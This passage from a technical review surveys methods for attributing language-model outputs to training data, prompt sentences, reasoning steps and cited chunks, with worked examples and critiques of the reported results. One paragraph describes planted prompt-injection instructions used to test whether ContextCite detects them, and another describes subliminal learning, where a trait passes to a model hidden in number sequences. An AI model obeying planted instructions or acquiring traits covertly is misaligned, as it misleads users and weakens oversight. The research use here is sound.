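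Liu and colleagues tested whether the documents were on the right topic, not whether they had affected the answer. They warn against treating a document as a cause of the output or as evidence for it, so a match alone is neither a contributive nor a corroborative attribution. A matching document can even contradict the output: the phrase "the bridge opened in 1998" also occurs in the sentence "It is a myth that the bridge opened in 1998." Liu and colleagues do suggest using the tool to check facts, by opening the document and judging the phrase in context.

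### Merged and accidental matches

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built SimpleTrace, a faster version of OLMoTrace, to measure how often models reproduce training text. They point out that OLMoTrace's merging step can highlight text that occurs nowhere in the training data. Suppose a model outputs "The bridge opened in 1932 after a fire". One training document contains "The bridge opened in 1932", and another contains "The hotel closed in 1932 after a fire". The two matches overlap at "in 1932", so OLMoTrace would highlight the model's whole sentence, although no document connects the bridge to a fire. SimpleTrace merges two matches only if the combined text also occurs in the training data.

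Short matches can also be accidental. Barmina and colleagues collected sentences from Wikipedia, other published text and a volunteer project, and kept only those that did not occur in full in the training data. The models had not written these sentences, so their training can't explain any matches. The longest match in each sentence still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest overall was 49 tokens.

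For this reason, they count a match as long only if it has at least 50 tokens. When they gave models everyday sentences to continue, only 0.4% to 0.9% of the continuations had a long match. With sentences chosen to resemble the training data, the figure was 1.4% to 2.8%. The longest match in a continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens, which is longer than a typical accidental match but well within the range of accidental matches. These models had not been trained to chat, and the figures for chat models may differ.

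Even a long match often doesn't identify a single document. When OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, generated text without a prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a long match, but most of the matching text was code, exercises and other material that occurs many times in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) similarly reports that a smaller OLMo model could reproduce the openings of many training documents, especially licences.

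Barmina and colleagues also gave models the first 50 tokens of a training document. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations had a long match, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long matches therefore came from other documents.

### Small changes in wording

A single changed word breaks a word-for-word match. In computer code, a programmer or a model can rename a variable without changing what the program does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such renaming. They cut fragments from known pieces of code and replaced some names with random strings. A name had a 20% chance of replacement, but only if it was longer than three characters and occurred more than twice in the fragment. They searched for the original among 100,000 pieces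 of code.

They compared OLMoTrace with their own method, HybridSourceTracker. It uses a neural network to find 100 similar pieces of code, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank as a percentage, so 100 would mean that the original always came first.

| Tokens in the fragment | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
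|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 26.1 | 31.4 | 39.2 | 44.3 | 53.4 | 59.1 | 67.3 |
| HybridSourceTracker | 10.5 | 35.0 | 68.9 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

Longer fragments helped OLMoTrace much less than HybridSourceTracker. Hardly any name occurs three times in seven tokens, so the renaming step left most of the shortest fragments unchanged. In longer fragments, the new names split the code into short matches that many files share, and the original no longer ranked first. HybridSourceTracker is less sensitive to this because it doesn't need the shared sequences to be next to each other. The gap between the methods may be somewhat too large, since HybridSourceTracker's scores appear to come from a test that renamed only half the fragments.

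The correct answer in this test is the file each fragment came from, so the scores measure how well a method finds a copied source. Gurioli and colleagues caution that finding a similar file does not show that a model memorised it.

### Matching by meaning

To find a paraphrase, a search has to compare meanings instead of words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a search for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They divided its training data into about 11 billion chunks, joining whole sentences until a chunk reached about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A separate network, called an embedding model, then turned each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers, with similar vectors for chunks with similar meanings. The compressed index takes up 808 gigabytes.

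To trace an answer, they divide it into chunks too and average Steerling's internal state over the tokens in each chunk. This gives a vector of 4,096 numbers, which can't be compared directly with the stored ones. A small network therefore converts it into a vector $\hat e$ of 1,024 numbers. Madsen and colleagues trained this network to minimise

$$1-\cos(\hat e, e^*),$$

where $e^*$ is the vector that the embedding model gives for the same chunk of text, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The search returns the training chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to $\hat e$.

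The search starts from the model's internal state but may reveal little about it. If the small network were perfectly accurate, $\hat e$ would point in the same direction as $e^*$, and the search would return the same chunks as a search using only the answer's text. It would then also return the same chunks for another model that wrote the same answer.

Madsen and colleagues describe the method as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They don't estimate what would happen without a training chunk. To measure the accuracy of the compressed index, they searched for 1,000 chunks that were already in it, and 96.8% appeared in the top ten results of their own search. Compression therefore rarely loses the nearest chunk, but the test doesn't show whether that chunk affected the answer.

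The method also can't identify individual sentences. It uses one vector for each chunk of about six sentences, so the other sentences in a chunk can dilute and hide the one that matches the answer.

### Models trained to name their sources

Another approach is to train the model itself to cite documents. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one an identifier. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then taught it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite an identifier. They tested it on questions about the other half.

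When the identifier followed every sentence in the training text, the model cited the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, but it mostly failed when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of the document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had then learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, whereas a question is about a single fact. An identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document.

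Repeating the identifier connects it with individual sentences, but all sentences in a document share the same identifier, so the model can still cite only the document. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite.

The benefit of repetition nearly disappeared on real text. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used document titles as identifiers for Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents. For questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct when the title came at the end of each piece of text, and 2.5% when it followed each fact.

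Adding synthetic questions and answers raised the figure to 32.6%. Some of the questions asked what a named document says, and others asked for facts along with their sources. In a separate test on the newly written documents, the model trained this way named the right title 95% of the time when it saw the full document, 73% when it saw part of it, and 54% when it saw a question and its own answer. Without the synthetic data, the figures were 27%, 6% and 8%.

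These scores measure whether the cited document supports the answer or matches the answer key, not whether the model learned the fact from it. The model generates the citation too, because it has learned to associate a fact with a title. The synthetic data contained seven times as many tokens as the original documents, so the model may have learned a fact mainly from the synthetic questions and still cite the original document.

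### From a match to a cause

A model can reproduce a passage word for word without an exact match in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model still completed some passages exactly after they were filtered out of the training data. Many of these passages followed a pattern, such as the alphabet or the days of a calendar. One was a list of American presidents with their terms of office. The prompt broke off in the middle of John Adams's dates, and the model finished them and went on to Jefferson and Madison.

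The model could have learned those dates from lists in other formats. If this list had stayed in the training data, a search would have returned it as a perfect match, even though the model could evidently produce the dates without it. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence, as the retraining tests by Dai and colleagues showed for grammar.

A long match to text without an obvious pattern is much better evidence. Barmina and colleagues cite a test in which an OLMo model reproduced 10-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were. With 50-token endings, it reproduced 0.02% of those that were not in its training data and 0.74% of those that were. If a model reproduces 50 tokens of a private letter, some copy of the letter in its training data almost certainly contributed. But if there are several copies, the match doesn't show which of them contributed.

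A text can also affect an output without sharing any of its wording. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a clear case, called subliminal learning. Researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a second model on those numbers alone. When they ask the second model for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it loves cats.

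The numbers must have caused the change, because the second model was fine-tuned only on them. But a search of the fine-tuning data for text about cats would find nothing, whether it compared words or meanings. As the paper's title indicates, the effect may be specific to LoRA, so it is not evidence that pretraining works this way.

Less extreme cases are probably more common. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top sentences they found for facts, and between 2% and 13% of these expressed only a relation, such as "capital of", without naming either entity. A search that favours rare words would rank such sentences low, because the names are the rarest words in the query.

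Even knowing the first model's trait may not be enough to trace the result. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the first model favoured one of 30 colours while it generated the numbers. Training the second model on those numbers often made it more likely to name a similar colour instead.

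## Attributing an answer to sentences in the prompt

Researchers can directly test how a sentence in the prompt affects an answer, instead of inferring its effect from a resemblance. They delete the sentence and recompute the probability of the same answer. This takes a single forward pass because the words of the answer are already known. Both runs use the same trained model, so training noise doesn't affect the comparison. Each run usually takes seconds at most, whereas detecting the effect of one sentence in the training data could take thousands of training runs.

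Deleting sentences one at a time takes one model run per sentence. It also misses any fact that the prompt states twice, because the model can still use the other copy.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) creates $n$ shortened prompts, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying in each one. For every shortened prompt, the model computes the probability $p$ of the original answer, and ContextCite converts this to log-odds, $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds are easier to predict by adding up the sentences' separate effects because, unlike probabilities, they aren't limited to values between 0 and 1.

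Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. ContextCite predicts the log-odds as $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, and chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_i$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $j$ numbers the shortened prompts. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that sets most of the weights to exactly zero, a technique known as LASSO. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score, and it estimates how much including the sentence raises the log-odds of the answer.

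In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences. Deleting each sentence in turn would take 98 runs, but ContextCite used 32. Normally, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but they were enough here because only two sentences mattered much and the penalty favours solutions with few non-zero weights. The log-odds fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

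In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k\log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. If $k$ stays the same, going from 98 sentences to 872, the most in any of the test prompts, requires only about 50% more runs.

ContextCite can also attribute a single statement instead of the whole answer. The same 32 runs give the probability of every statement, so attributing another statement requires only a new fit.

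### How well the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries, questions about Wikipedia articles, and questions that require combining several documents. Prompts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences, depending on the dataset. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the answer's probability fell. They also calculated the LDS from random deletions. Both tests remove the same units that ContextCite scores, and removing the scored units is rarely possible with training data.

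With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention weights and similarity of meaning. Average attention did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. Increasing the number of runs, up to 256, could improve ContextCite's scores.

In another test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues created a known cause by planting instructions in articles to make the model give a particular wrong response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In two small tests on Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks that used computer-optimised strings.

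ContextCite was probably right in one of these misses. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the planted string, the model still refused.

Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its answers were correct when given only the top-scoring sources instead of the whole prompt. Its answers improved when it answered again from those sources alone. For questions that required combining documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept every document that contained a top-scoring sentence, so these results do not show that the sentences alone would have been enough.

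The ContextCite paper also tested single words as units, on a reading-comprehension dataset. For an answer that mentioned a 26-yard field goal, the highest-scoring word was "26". Word-level ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences, and the paper suggests it may need more runs. One possible reason is that an answer depends on many words but few sentences, which makes the penalty less appropriate. Another is that words depend on each other more strongly. For example, deleting "26" from "a 26-yard field goal" also changes what "yard" contributes, which a sum of separate effects can't represent.

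### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Adding up separate effects can also fail for sentences. Suppose two sentences in a prompt state the same fact. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 when at least one of them is in the prompt and 0.1 when both are removed. The table compares the actual log-odds with the best linear fit to the four cases, ignoring the penalty.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability | Log-odds | Linear fit |
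|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Only the first | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Only the second | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Each of the two sentences gets a score of 2.2. These scores are more useful than those from leave-one-out, which are both zero. But the fit wrongly predicts that deleting one sentence would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75.

The scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. A copy matters only when all the others are missing, so with five copies each score is $4.4/2^4$, or about 0.3. Only one in 32 random prompts would lack all five copies. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that every prompt includes at least one copy, in which case ContextCite's runs provide no evidence that the fact matters.

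Now suppose the model needs both sentences, as in the earlier example of the poet from Amsterdam. The log-odds are 2.2 with both sentences and −2.2 otherwise. The best linear fit again gives each sentence a score of 2.2, so ContextCite's scores can't distinguish two copies of a fact from two steps of an argument. We can tell them apart by deleting each high-scoring sentence by itself from the full prompt. This changes the log-odds by 0 if the sentence is a copy and by 4.4 if it is a necessary step.

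As a more general check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few of the random deletions and seeing whether the scores predict their effects. If they don't, the user shouldn't trust the scores for that answer.

### Deletions that change the meaning of other sentences

Removing a sentence can change what the remaining text means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the last sentence becomes false. If the answer then changes, part of the change comes from that false statement.

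The highest-scoring sentences can depend on their neighbours in this way. When Llama-3-70B answered a question about the musician Steven Wilson, one high-scoring sentence was "It was released by Kscope Music Records on 26 September 2011", and the album was named in the sentence before. In that dataset the album's title also appears above the text, so "it" still made sense if the previous sentence was deleted, but most prompts don't repeat such information.

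Blocking the model's attention to a sentence, instead of deleting it, leaves the other words in their original positions. But it doesn't solve the problem with the pronoun, because the model can still connect "he" to John.

### Statements that rest on earlier statements

Suppose a prompt gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement depends on the prompt, but ContextCite may not attribute it to any sentence there, because it computes the statement's probability given the preceding text, including the model's first statement, which already gives the year.

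Long conversations contain many such chains. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces them by finding the earlier turns that a statement depends on, then attributing each of those turns in the same way until it reaches text from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches the result of a tool, such as a booking search, it moves to the turn in which the model called the tool.

In one conversation, an airline's assistant said that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single round of attribution pointed to a message that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Repeated attribution also found the turn where the customer gave a health reason for cancelling.

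On a set of airline and retail conversations, repeating the attribution raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87% across four models and two attention-based methods. Tang and colleagues used language models to create most of the answer key, with some human checks. The key records where information appears in the conversation, so the test doesn't measure what would have changed if that information had been removed.

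ContextCite also improved with repeated rounds. In a single round, it found only about 40% of the original sources in the shorter of the two sets of conversations. Tang and colleagues attribute this to its penalty, because they used only 64 runs for conversations that typically had 77 sentences. Having more sentences than runs caused no problem in the Antarctica example, where only two sentences mattered. Another likely reason is that later turns had restated the information, so deleting the original source made little difference.

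### Learning which attention heads to use

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 times for every new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids most of this computation by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head's weights determine how much information it takes from every earlier token. Some heads attend to the facts an answer uses, while others attend mostly to unrelated text.

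Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$. The score of a sentence $s$ for an answer $Y$ is

$$\sum_h \theta_h\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j\in Y}\sum_{i\in s} a^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to prompt token $i$ when the model produces answer token $j$. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so one calculation provides both.

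AT2 learns its coefficients by running the model on 32 random ablations for each of 2,000 example answers. It then chooses the coefficients whose scores best predict the resulting changes in log-odds. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes, but it happens only once per model. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 therefore uses less computation overall than ContextCite with 32 runs per answer after about 2,000 answers.

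Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on four summarisation and question-answering datasets, attributing answers to both sentences and tokens. It performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to many ablations for each answer. It also worked well for Phi-3.5-mini, while plain average attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Although the researchers learned the coefficients by removing single tokens, the coefficients also predicted the effects of removing sentences.

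This is some of the best evidence for token-level scores, because the tests remove tokens from the prompt and measure the effect. But they remove either the five highest-scoring tokens together or random sets of tokens, so they don't check each token's score against the effect of removing that token alone.

### Scoring tokens by their nearest neighbours

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from single tokens and doesn't remove anything from the prompt. It stores each prompt token with a vector that represents the words before it. To attribute a token in the answer, it computes a similar vector for the question and the answer so far, then finds the ten closest stored vectors. It treats these neighbours as a simple predictor that predicts the token stored with the nearest vector, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a correct prediction.

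Suppose the answer token is "1932", and the three closest prompt tokens, from nearest to farthest, are "1932", "1998" and another "1932". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1 because the full set produces the correct guess. The "1998" gets a negative value because it leads to a wrong guess whenever the nearest "1932" is absent. To score a sentence, TokenShapley adds up its tokens' values for all the answer tokens of interest.

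TokenShapley can give a positive score only to prompt tokens identical to the answer token, so it suits names, dates and numbers copied from the prompt. If the prompt contains "thirty-two" and the answer contains "32", the source can't get a positive score.

| Test | TokenShapley | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right passage, QuoteSum | 92.5% | 83.9% (similarity of internal states) |
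| Finding the right passage, Verifiability-Granular | 82.2% | 70.8% (similarity of internal states) |
| Finding the labelled sentences, Natural Questions (F1) | 0.417 | 0.412 (ContextCite, 256 runs) |
| Fall in log-probability after removal, news summaries | 1.01 | 1.38 (ContextCite, 64 runs) |

Where results are separate for each model, the table gives those for Llama-3. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. In the first two tests, the answers come with the datasets, and the answer key lists a passage for each marked phrase, so a high score doesn't show that TokenShapley found the right token within the passage. Only the last test measures effects on the model. Removing ContextCite's choices made the summary about four times less probable, compared with 2.7 times for TokenShapley's. Xiao and colleagues point out that ContextCite is designed to predict this measure. That is a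 fair explanation of its lead, but contributive attribution is supposed to predict the same thing.

The near tie on Natural Questions and the gap on removal fit findings from training data attribution, where the best methods for finding supporting text are often not the best for finding what caused the output.

### Scoring larger units first

Another way to get fine-grained scores is to split only the parts of the prompt that seem important. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe MExGen, a framework that can score whole documents or paragraphs, then split the highest-scoring ones into sentences, phrases or words. In their experiments, they started with sentences, then split at most three into phrases for summaries and one into words for questions about a short passage.

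Scoring sentences first, and then only the words of the highest-scoring sentence, greatly reduces the number of runs. One version of MExGen uses about ten runs per unit. For a prompt of 30 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 6,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 300, and scoring the 20 words of the highest-scoring sentence alongside the other 29 sentences takes another 490. But MExGen doesn't score the individual words in a sentence that scores low at first, so it can miss an important word there.

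MExGen also removes fewer units at a time than ContextCite, at most three in this version. The shortened prompts therefore stay closer to the original, but it rarely removes several copies of the same fact together.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed units in order of importance, up to 20% of the text, and measured how quickly the output's log-probability fell. On news summaries by a small model, the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the fall is faster, was 14.7 for MExGen and 10.7 for PartitionSHAP, an existing method that groups neighbouring tokens. On questions about short passages, the figures were 61.2 and 59.4. Scoring each unit by removing it alone did almost as well as the full MExGen method, with 14.1 on the summaries and 59.9 on the questions. Much of MExGen's advantage on the summaries may therefore come from its choice of units.

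They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred sentence scores or a mixture of sentences and phrases. The practitioners chose the mixture 56.2% of the time and sentences alone 43.8% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study used only ten news articles, so it could easily have missed a real preference.

### Sentences compared with words

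Tang and colleagues tested whether smaller units help. They ran Tokengeist with sentences and with words as units, on 62 statements from the ConFETTI set of conversations and 60 from the TauBench set. Their main measure was an F1 score, from 0 to 1, for the links between turns.

With average attention, sentences did better by 0.16 on ConFETTI and 0.13 on TauBench. With AT2, they did better by 0.11 on ConFETTI, but the results on TauBench were mixed. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and other common tokens. Tokengeist gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring unit, so a single comma can determine a whole turn's score when the units are words. When the units are sentences, the comma's attention is combined with that of every other token in the sentence.

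AttnTrace, which averages attention over 30 random samples of the prompt, worked better with words than with sentences. On TauBench, using words raised its F1 score by 0.07 and the share of original sources it found by 28 percentage points. Tang and colleagues still use sentences for all three methods because AttnTrace takes too long with words.

The comparison involved one model and about 60 statements from each dataset, and it measured only whether the method linked the right turns. A sentence-level method could succeed even if it chose the wrong sentence in the right turn, so the results don't show that its sentence scores were more accurate than the word scores.

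### Sentences in the model's own reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates the final answer, so the same methods apply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to attribute the final responses of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B to its reasoning and any text in the prompt. AT2 again did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many ablations for each response.

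Hiding a sentence from finished reasoning can make it seem less important than it was. Suppose a model writes, "Let me convert this to decimal instead", then spends 20 sentences on the conversion. Hiding the first sentence afterwards may barely affect the answer, because the later sentences still contain the results. But the model might never have attempted the conversion if it hadn't written that sentence.

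Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model rewrite everything that follows. To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, they generate 100 continuations that begin with $S$ and 100 that begin just before it, where the model can write a different sentence $T$. They discard continuations in which $T$ means nearly the same as $S$, then compare the two distributions of final answers:

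$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T \text{ differs from } S)\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, suppose half the continuations reach the right answer without $S$ and 90% reach it with $S$, and all the others give the same wrong answer. The importance is

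$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of that length needs about 14,000 continuations. Generating each one is much slower than computing the probability of existing text.

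The sentences that most influenced the answer were usually plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to recheck a step. Sentences that carried out calculations had less influence. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations mattered most. Both results make sense, because a calculation often supplies the answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

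The resampling measure gives noisy estimates for predictable sentences. If the model almost always writes the same thing at a certain point, few of the 100 continuations contain a meaningfully different alternative.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct links between sentences by blocking all attention to one sentence and recording how the model's predictions changed in each later one. They compared these effects with a version of the resampling measure that estimates how much one sentence raises the chance of another appearing. The two measures agreed weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, so sentences that rank highly on one often don't on the other. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling includes indirect effects through the sentences in between, while blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct effect.

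## Whether a single sentence is enough evidence for a claim

Deleting text from a prompt shows what an answer depended on, but most users see only the citations a model writes beside its claims. These corroborative citations are meant to support a claim, not to show what caused the model to make it. In many benchmarks, models are asked to cite single sentences, which assumes that a sentence can support a claim without the text around it.

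### What a sentence means outside its context

Suppose a user asks a system to name George Harrison's first solo album, and it answers "Wonderwall Music". The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." Nobody can check that sentence by itself, because "he" could be anyone. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete, because the date is missing.

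*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). AIS restates the reply so that it keeps its meaning without the conversation: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Linguists call such a restatement an explicature. The claim is attributable if a reader would agree that the restated sentence is true "according to the source". AIS does not assess whether the source itself is right.

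Human raters apply the test in two stages. They first read the output and the conversation without the source, and judge whether they can understand the output. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at the start made raters stricter about unclear wording. Only 43% of 200 conversational answers from one small model passed the first stage, and raters judged 83% of those fully supported.

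AIS restates the claim but not the source, which can be just as hard to interpret out of context. In the Harrison example, one sentence of a short source paragraph gives his date of birth, and the next reads, "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968." Working out his age takes both dates, and only the first sentence shows whose album it was, so the paragraph supports the claim but neither sentence does alone. AIS lets a system cite several pieces of text together, and raters can flag a source that is too short to understand.

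### Citation quality at different sizes

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the citable unit affects citations. They gave models a question and a long document split into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences. The models wrote an answer and cited chunk numbers after each statement. The models always saw the whole document, so only the division into chunks changed.

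The four models had 8, 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters. The 585 questions came from four datasets, whose documents averaged between 4,600 and 17,500 words. Across all the chunk sizes, the models wrote 60,976 statements.

Another language model judged the citations. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited chunks that contain some relevant information. Recall, $R$, is 1 if the cited chunks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The main measure is the F1 score:

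$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When chunks are larger, statements also cite more text. Citing two chunks means citing 16 sentences if each chunk has eight, but only two if each chunk is a single sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore compared statements only with others that cited a similar number of sentences. They excluded statements that cited no sentences, one sentence, or at least 64.

Citation F1 was generally lowest with chunks of one or two sentences. It peaked at four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and at 16 or 32 in the other four. The table gives the percentage gain in F1 from the smallest usable chunk size to the best one.

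| Sentences cited | Smallest chunk | 8B model | 20B model | 70B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 22 | 29 | 35 | 48 |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 67 | 52 | 80 | 52 |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 2 | 34 | 70 | 97 |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 42 | 39 | 39 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sentence-level citation misses out on gains of 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. However, only the top two rows of their results start from single sentences, because models rarely cited 16 or more sentences one by one. The gains in those rows range from 22% to 80%, with a median of about 50%.

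Larger models gained more in two of the four rows, but not in the other two. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the 120-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.393 to 0.773, while the smallest model's hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at combining information from several sentences, so they lose more when the text is cut up. Chunk size can also change which model looks best. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the largest model ranked last of the four with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks.

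Chunk size had little effect on the correctness of the answers. Moving from single sentences to the chunk size that gave each model its best citations raised citation F1 by 18% to 59% overall, and changed correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%. Within the 16–31 range, correctness was 14% to 22% lower for three of the models than with finer chunks. But the overall figures are more reliable, because Wang and colleagues scored correctness for whole answers, and the statements in one answer can fall into several ranges.

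The best chunk size also depended on the task. When the 70-billion-parameter model summarised government reports and cited 16 to 31 sentences, F1 was 0.901 with 16-sentence chunks and 0.653 with two-sentence chunks. The evidence in these reports tends to form long continuous passages. For questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, four-sentence chunks worked best, with an F1 of 0.602, compared with 0.315 for two sentences and 0.459 for 16. When statements answering those questions cited only four to seven sentences, single-sentence chunks did slightly better than any larger size.

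### Whether the scoring favours larger chunks

The precision measure counts a whole chunk as correct if any part of it is relevant, which is more likely when the chunk is larger. Suppose three of eight neighbouring sentences are relevant, and together they fully support a claim. If the model cites all eight separately, precision is 0.375 and F1 is 0.55. If it cites them as one chunk, both are 1. The cited text is the same, but F1 is 83% higher, a larger gain than all but one in the table.

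Precision rose steeply in the experiment as chunks got longer. For the largest model and statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, it went from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks.

Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias, because the judge assesses all the cited text together. Recall peaked below the largest available chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is good evidence that very large chunks make citations worse, but the objection concerns the improvement from small chunks to medium ones. In seven of the 16 combinations, recall was highest with the smallest chunks, so the gain in F1 came from precision. In the other nine, larger chunks improved recall. Six of those nine involve the two largest models, which fits the idea that these models benefit more from larger chunks.

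Wang and colleagues also point out that a model citing single sentences could maximise precision by choosing only the most relevant one, but the models kept adding others. For statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, the models listed about nine separate sentences on average, of which only 30% to 39% were relevant. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that models identify the right region of a document but work with more than a sentence at a time. Citing so many irrelevant sentences is a real fault, but the analysis leaves out every statement for which a model cited just one sentence, so it can't show how good those citations were.

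Matching statements by the amount of cited text creates another imbalance. Suppose a claim rests on one sentence and the model cites one chunk for it. With eight-sentence chunks, the citation contains eight sentences, so the claim enters the 8–15 range. With single-sentence chunks, the citation contains one sentence, so the analysis excludes the claim. The single-sentence results in that range therefore come only from claims for which the model cited at least eight sentences, and these are probably harder to support. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the range has 339 statements with single-sentence chunks and 1,077 with eight-sentence chunks. Each of the 1,077 cites exactly one chunk, since two would contain 16 sentences. Wang and colleagues argue that the different numbers don't matter because their analysis measures the quality of citations, not their frequency, but that doesn't make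 the claims equally difficult to support.

Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the results exaggerates the gain too, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. To check this, Wang and colleagues chose one chunk size for each dataset using half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences. On average, the gain was 73% of that from choosing the size with hindsight. The main version of this test doesn't match statements by the amount of text they cite, so it avoids the imbalance described above. But statements then cite more text when chunks are larger, and the precision measure still favours larger chunks.

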